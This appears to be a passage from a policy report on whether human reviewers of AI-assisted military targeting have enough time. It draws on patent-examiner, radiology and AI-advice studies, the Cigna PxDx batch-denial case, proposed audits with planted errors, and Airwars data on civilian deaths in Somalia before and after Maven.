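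Calling a review "inadequate" could mean that reviewers skipped required checks or that they reached wrong decisions. A severe enough shortage of time can prove that they skipped checks, but showing that they made more wrong decisions also requires evidence that reviewers make more mistakes when they have less time.

### A minimum built from the reviewer's duties

Few sources give times for individual steps. The documented times range from 20 seconds for checking that a person was a man to five hours for vetting a whole recommendation. These are the times people spent, so none of them shows the minimum needed for adequate review.

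A minimum can instead be built from the times for four duties that appear in American and Israeli procedures. The times in this table are all assumed, and they add up to the five minutes and the one hour assumed earlier for lawyers.

| Duty | Isolated rocket launcher | House with people in it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity by comparing independent sources | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Check the date of each source and look at the latest image | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
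| Estimate how many civilians are present | 1 minute | 25 minutes |
| Weigh the expected harm against the military advantage | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |

The average minimum review time depends heavily on the mix of targets. It is 10.5 minutes if a tenth of the targets are occupied houses and the rest are isolated launchers, and 32.5 minutes if half are houses. The low estimate for Israel's lawyers, 15 minutes per target, would cover all four duties only if no more than about 18 per cent of the targets were houses (own arithmetic).

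Several people can share the four duties. If analysts confirm the identity and estimate the number of civilians, a lawyer may need only to read their findings and do the weighing. The time required for all four duties should then be compared with the combined labour of everyone involved (T), and the time required for each person's part with the time that person had (t).

Some checks can't be hurried. The coalition against the Islamic State, for example, usually wanted hours of uninterrupted video before a scheduled attack. If each of Gaza's 423 targets a day had needed four hours of video, with one analyst watching each feed (both assumed), the watching alone would have taken 1,692 person-hours a day. That is more than the 1,500 hours of review assumed for Israel's whole targeting directorate (own arithmetic). The total would be lower if analysts watched several feeds at once or software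 flagged movement.

### Patent examiners and radiologists with less time

The largest body of evidence on review time comes from patents. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied 1.4 million applications to the US Patent Office and about 9,000 examiners. The office allows examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. In artificial intelligence, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 hours at GS-14. The researchers could therefore compare the same examiner's decisions before and after each cut.

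As examiners' hours fell by about half, their grant rates rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, against an average rate of 68 per cent. The lower figure allows for years of experience. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. To check the quality of the extra patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. After the cuts, a smaller share of the inventions that American examiners approved also received patents there.

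Supervisors generally assign applications to examiners at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better inventions. Two of the promotions also gave examiners more power to sign off on work alone, which could have raised grant rates by itself, but the rates also rose after the earlier promotions.

Haste led to more patent approvals because the law requires examiners to grant an application unless they can set out a reason to reject it, and a grant needs almost no written justification. Target reviewers would show the same bias if they had to justify a rejection but could approve with a click. If incomplete files can't go forward, a shortage of time should instead lead to fewer approvals or a longer queue. The size of the effect in patents can't be applied to targeting, because examiners spend 19 hours on an average application, and halving that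 may have quite different consequences from halving a ten-minute review.

Radiology is closer to targeting because radiologists look for small signs in images. In a pilot experiment, five radiologists each read 12 imaging studies at their normal speed and 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 studies (10 per cent) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (about 27 per cent) at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed. With so few readings, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points, even if the readings are treated as independent (own arithmetic).

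AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study of ordinary work at a London teaching hospital, where reporting speed seemed to play less of a role in errors than other human and technical factors. This differs from the experiment's result, but the two may be compatible. Radiologists who set their own pace probably read easy scans quickly and slow down for hard ones, whereas those in the experiment had to read everything faster. A targeting staff is more like the radiologists in the experiment if it has a fixed list to finish by nightfall, and more like those in the hospital if it can put difficult cases aside.

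### Checking an AI's advice under time pressure

Reviewers of software-generated targets see the software's answer from the start. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, measured how much weight 28 participants gave to an AI's advice. On such scales, 0 normally means keeping one's own first estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. The average weight was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017). People with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

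An increase of 0.06 is modest, and it measures reliance, not error. If the advice is usually right, people who follow it more closely may make fewer mistakes. Harm occurs when the software is wrong and the reviewer would otherwise have noticed.

Whether people see a machine's recommendation before or after making their own decision could matter as much as how much time they have. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support in emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people made their own decision and then saw the AI's recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. The paper suggests that time pressure may make people stick to whatever came first, whether their own judgement or the machine's recommendation. In targeting with software such as Lavender or Maven, the machine's nomination often comes first, so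 reviewers short of time would tend to stick to it.

But the same paper cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster when the recommendation came first, with similar accuracy. Showing the software's answer first can therefore save time with little loss of accuracy, at least when the answers are good enough. None of these experiments involved a decision to kill someone, and a short task on a screen doesn't reproduce a commander's demands or a 12-hour shift. They give better evidence that time pressure can change how people use advice than about how many wrong targets reviewers approve as a result.

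### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

A case from American health insurance shows what the division can establish with internal records. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained documents from the insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total (own arithmetic).

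One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Assuming she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, we calculate that she had at most 9.5 seconds per claim. That is too little time to open and read a patient's file, so this conclusion does not depend on the company's own figure of 1.2 seconds. Insurance laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons, and regulators told ProPublica they expect the doctor to examine patient records.

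People who knew the system confirmed that doctors didn't open the files. Software compared the diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments, and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and told the reporters it was incorrect that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It issued a longer defence on 27 July 2023, in a press release responding to what it called "media misrepresentations" (Cigna, 2023). Cigna adds on its fact page that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94 per cent of the claims automatically, and runs only after the patient has had the treatment. A physician can resubmit a refused claim with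 a corrected code. The company describes the software as simple code matching without AI and maintains that its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, but it doesn't mention the 1.2 seconds.

If the 300,000 denials were 6 per cent of claims, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months (own arithmetic, assuming the percentage held for that period). Cigna's best argument is that a computer can compare two codes as well as a doctor can. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* also objects to the reporters' main example, a refused test for vitamin D deficiency, though its writer has little doubt that Cigna and other insurers refuse claims they should pay.

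The patient in that example, Nick van Terheyden, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. The test itself had revealed the deficiency. An outside doctor later found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor appears to have consulted his records and presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds, but reached the same wrong answer.

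The Cigna records contain information missing from every military case. They give the number of decisions for each doctor and the average time per decision for one identifiable step, so there is no need to guess the staff size or the review share. An equivalent military record would list how many targets each lawyer approved and how long each file was open. The lack of any appeal after a strike is a reason to set a higher minimum review time for targets than for insurance claims. Patients can appeal against a wrong refusal, though ProPublica found that Cigna expected only 5 per cent to do so.

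### The case for short reviews

A short final review can be reasonable if analysts have already studied the target carefully. An officer who receives a file that analysts built over weeks, with recent images and a finished estimate of civilian harm, may need only a few minutes to see whether anything is missing. Making every approver repeat the analysts' work would use hours that staff could spend on harder cases. Simple targets also need less study, and software can cut the time that staff spend gathering data. Decisions could therefore improve even as review time falls.

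This defence depends largely on whether the checks are independent. Suppose 100 nominations are wrong, analysts catch 90 of them, and a short final check catches half of the remaining ten. Five wrong targets get through. If the final reviewer relies on the same faulty record as the analysts, all ten may get through (own arithmetic, inputs assumed). The outdated database entry behind the Minab strike was this kind of error, and another reader of the same entry would probably have missed it too. Two minutes spent on a new satellite image might have been more likely to reveal the error than another two hours spent on the old file.

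Reviewers can spend ample time on a decision and still approve what the machine suggested. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer to decide, but tended to follow the AI more often when it was wrong. This was a trend in a small set of measures, so it is weak evidence that higher stakes make people worse at spotting errors. It does count against the assumption that people who take longer use the time to question the advice.

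*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the most persuasive AI explanations made people much slower but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it explained its predictions, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. A military system that attaches a fluent justification to each target could lengthen reviews in the same way, because officers would spend the extra time reading it.

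Longer decisions can also be a sign of difficulty. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the accuracy of people's first answers was 2.2 percentage points lower for each additional ten seconds they spent on an image. The average response took 14 seconds. This is probably because people spent longer on images they found hard, rather than because thinking longer made them less accurate. Data from a targeting office would have the same problem, because the files with the longest reviews might also contain the most mistakes.

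Motivation seems to matter too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying participants for correct answers made them more willing to override an AI's advice, and that this improved their accuracy. Payment did not fully restore their willingness to withhold judgement to the level of people who had received no advice. For a target reviewer, withholding judgement would mean sending the file back for more intelligence. Whether reviewers do that probably depends on how their superiors respond as well as on how much time they have. The Israeli officer who said his superiors constantly demanded more targets was working under incentives that rewarded approval.

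### Rejection rates

Militaries could answer some of these questions with records they may already have. The number of rejections shows at least that reviewers used their power to reject targets. In 2025 Israeli defence sources told Ynet that reviewers had rejected hundreds of targets, some because hostages might be present, but did not say how many had been proposed. If "hundreds" means 300, reviewers rejected 30 per cent of targets if 1,000 were proposed, but 3 per cent if 10,000 were (own arithmetic).

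Even a known rejection rate does not show how many approved targets are wrong. Suppose reviewers never reject a correct target. If 5 per cent of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch them all, the rejection rate is 5 per cent and every approved target is correct. If half of the nominations are wrong and reviewers catch only a tenth of those, the rejection rate is also 5 per cent, but 47 per cent of the approved targets are wrong (own arithmetic). Interpreting the rejection rate therefore also requires knowing the share of nominations that were wrong.

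It would also help to know why staff rejected targets. Rejecting a target because hostages may be nearby reveals little about how carefully staff estimated the number of other civilians. Separate rejection rates for analysts, lawyers and commanders would show which of them stopped bad targets. If the lawyers' rate stayed near zero for months, either the earlier checks were very good or the legal review had become a formality.

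### Timestamps and planted errors

Timestamps would show how review time varied between targets, not just the average. A log of when a reviewer opened a file, which images they viewed and when the decision came could reveal 50 approvals in the same ten seconds. It would also allow a version of the patent study that compares the same officer's rejection rate on busy and quiet days. Unlike patent applications, targets don't reach reviewers at random, so the comparison would have to account for different kinds of target. Logged time can also differ from actual review time, because a lawyer may discuss a file by phone without opening it, or leave it open during lunch.

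Such records may lack even basic facts. In March 2026, a US military spokesperson told reporters that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If the military can't tell which strikes involved AI, it can't easily compare their review with that of other strikes.

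An audit with planted errors would measure accuracy more directly than review time does. Auditors would add files with known faults to the reviewers' queue, such as an old photograph, a wrong address or a school beside the aimpoint, and count how many the reviewers caught. They would have to do this in an exercise or keep the files from reaching any unit that could attack. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted faults, the 95 per cent range for their detection rate would be about 72 to 88 per cent. If they caught all 20 in a smaller test, they could still be missing up to 14 per cent of faults (own arithmetic, treating the faults as independent).

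Auditors could also test the effect of time by randomly assigning some reviewers two minutes per file and others ten. If both groups caught planted errors at the same rate, that would support the defence of short reviews for that kind of error. The manual sample taken before Lavender was widely used could not show whether review time matters, because it tested the software's list, not the people who later approved names from it. Tests with planted errors also have limits, because staff who know about an audit may be more careful than usual, and auditors can plant only the errors they have thought of.

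### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Civilian harm is the outcome that matters most, but it is a poor measure of review quality. A careful reviewer may approve a strike that is expected to kill civilians, because the law allows some harm in proportion to the military advantage, while a wrong target approved carelessly may turn out to be empty. The number of deaths also changes with where forces attack, which weapons they use and how often they attack.

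In *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. The Intercept also published the investigation, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The counts in this table come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept version. The last row is this report's own calculation.

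| Airwars' records for Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths rose 3.2-fold, mostly because the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by about a third (own arithmetic). The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the shares represent 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, the difference is about 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range from roughly −4 to +17 (own arithmetic).

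Other changes happened around the time Maven arrived. Shortly before, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Bot Mutiny notes that the investigation includes these factors, along with the caveat that AI's part in the harm is almost impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

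The early software also differed from what US forces used in Iran. According to Katrina Manson's book, its detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30 per cent and sometimes below 10, although those rates may not apply to Somalia, where the first training footage came from. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures neither support nor refute that claim, since nobody knows how many civilians would have died without Maven. They also don't include review times, so they can't show whether faster approval contributed to the deaths.

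Outcome data also depend on which deaths a military accepts as civilian. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the attack killed two men and severed the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. In an official count of civilian harm, the attack could therefore appear as a success for the software and the person who approved it.
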